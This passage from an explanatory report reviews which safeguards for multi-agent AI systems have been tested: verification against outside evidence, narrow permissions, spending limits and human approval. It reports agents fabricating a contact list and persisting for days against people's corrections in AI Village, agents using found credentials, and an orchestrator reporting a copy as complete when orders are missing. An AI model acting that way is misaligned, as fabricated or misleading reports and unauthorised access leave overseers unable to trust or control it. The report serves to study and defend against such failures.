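All the incidents come from one platform, its own team diagnosed them, and the team was more likely to write down interesting failures than others. The incidents are good evidence that these failures happen, but not of how often they happen. Many of the remedies are in use, but the platform was also changing in other ways, so Shaikh and colleagues don't claim to have measured the remedies' benefit. They have designed a controlled trial but not run it. They also haven't built the record of completed actions meant to stop a retry from repeating them.

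### Which safeguards have been tested

Reid and colleagues describe many possible controls but don't rank or test them, leaving organizations to choose according to cost and risk. Few of the companies they consulted had deliberately connected several agents, apart from those using coding tools, so practical experience is limited. Companies also seldom publish the failures they catch internally.

Checking results against the world has the best experimental support. In OrchestraBench, Claude repaired most faults when it had a correct value to compare with, and very few without one. On the Agent Mesh platform, starting the finished product and using it like a visitor revealed three defects that every other check had missed.

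The check has to use evidence that the agents didn't create. Reid and colleagues describe a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a group chat and files. OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Claude created an empty file with the list's name, and other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list for four days, although people kept telling them it didn't exist. In the shop, a file called "verification_complete" would be equally poor evidence of verification if a subagent had written it.

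The case for narrow permissions rests mostly on logic. A database that blocks deletions will block them whatever the brief contains and however confident the agent is. Reid and colleagues recommend giving each subagent only the permissions its task needs and checking its authority again at every sensitive action, but they don't measure the effect. One limit of this approach is that agents can use credentials they find, as they did in the Hugging Face attack. Another is that a permission based on a wrong diagnosis can make a job impossible, as the 107 wasted turns show. Separate workspaces also restrict what agents can damage, but researchers have mainly tested their effect on coding scores.

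Limits on a tree's depth and number of subagents are already in use and keep the tree finite. Khan's locked spending limit held in every test. It is less clear how much these limits reduce the risk of catastrophe, because a single agent can delete a database. Wang's harm budget addresses that risk directly, but Wang hasn't tested it with language models.

Human approval before irreversible steps is hard to do well. If 300 agents each ask for approval once an hour, one reviewer has 12 seconds per request. Reid and colleagues warn that reviewers come to trust automated results too much and that constant requests make them less attentive. They suggest limiting each reviewer's workload, letting software handle low-risk, reversible actions, and planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them. *Cordon*'s results cover the overhead of asking for approval, not whether people approve the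 right things.

False alarms make the reviewer's job harder. Suppose 2% of deletion requests are wrong, and a program flags 90% of those but also 5% of the correct ones. Out of 1,000 requests, it flags 18 wrong ones and 49 correct ones, so 73% of its warnings are false. An owner who sees mostly false warnings may start to ignore them.

The owner also needs better evidence than the orchestrator's report. If the request reads "Copy complete. Delete the old database?", the owner has no more reason to refuse than the orchestrator did. If a program has counted the orders and the request reads "Old database: 200,000 orders. New database: 196,000. Delete the old database?", the owner can see the problem without reading any transcripts.
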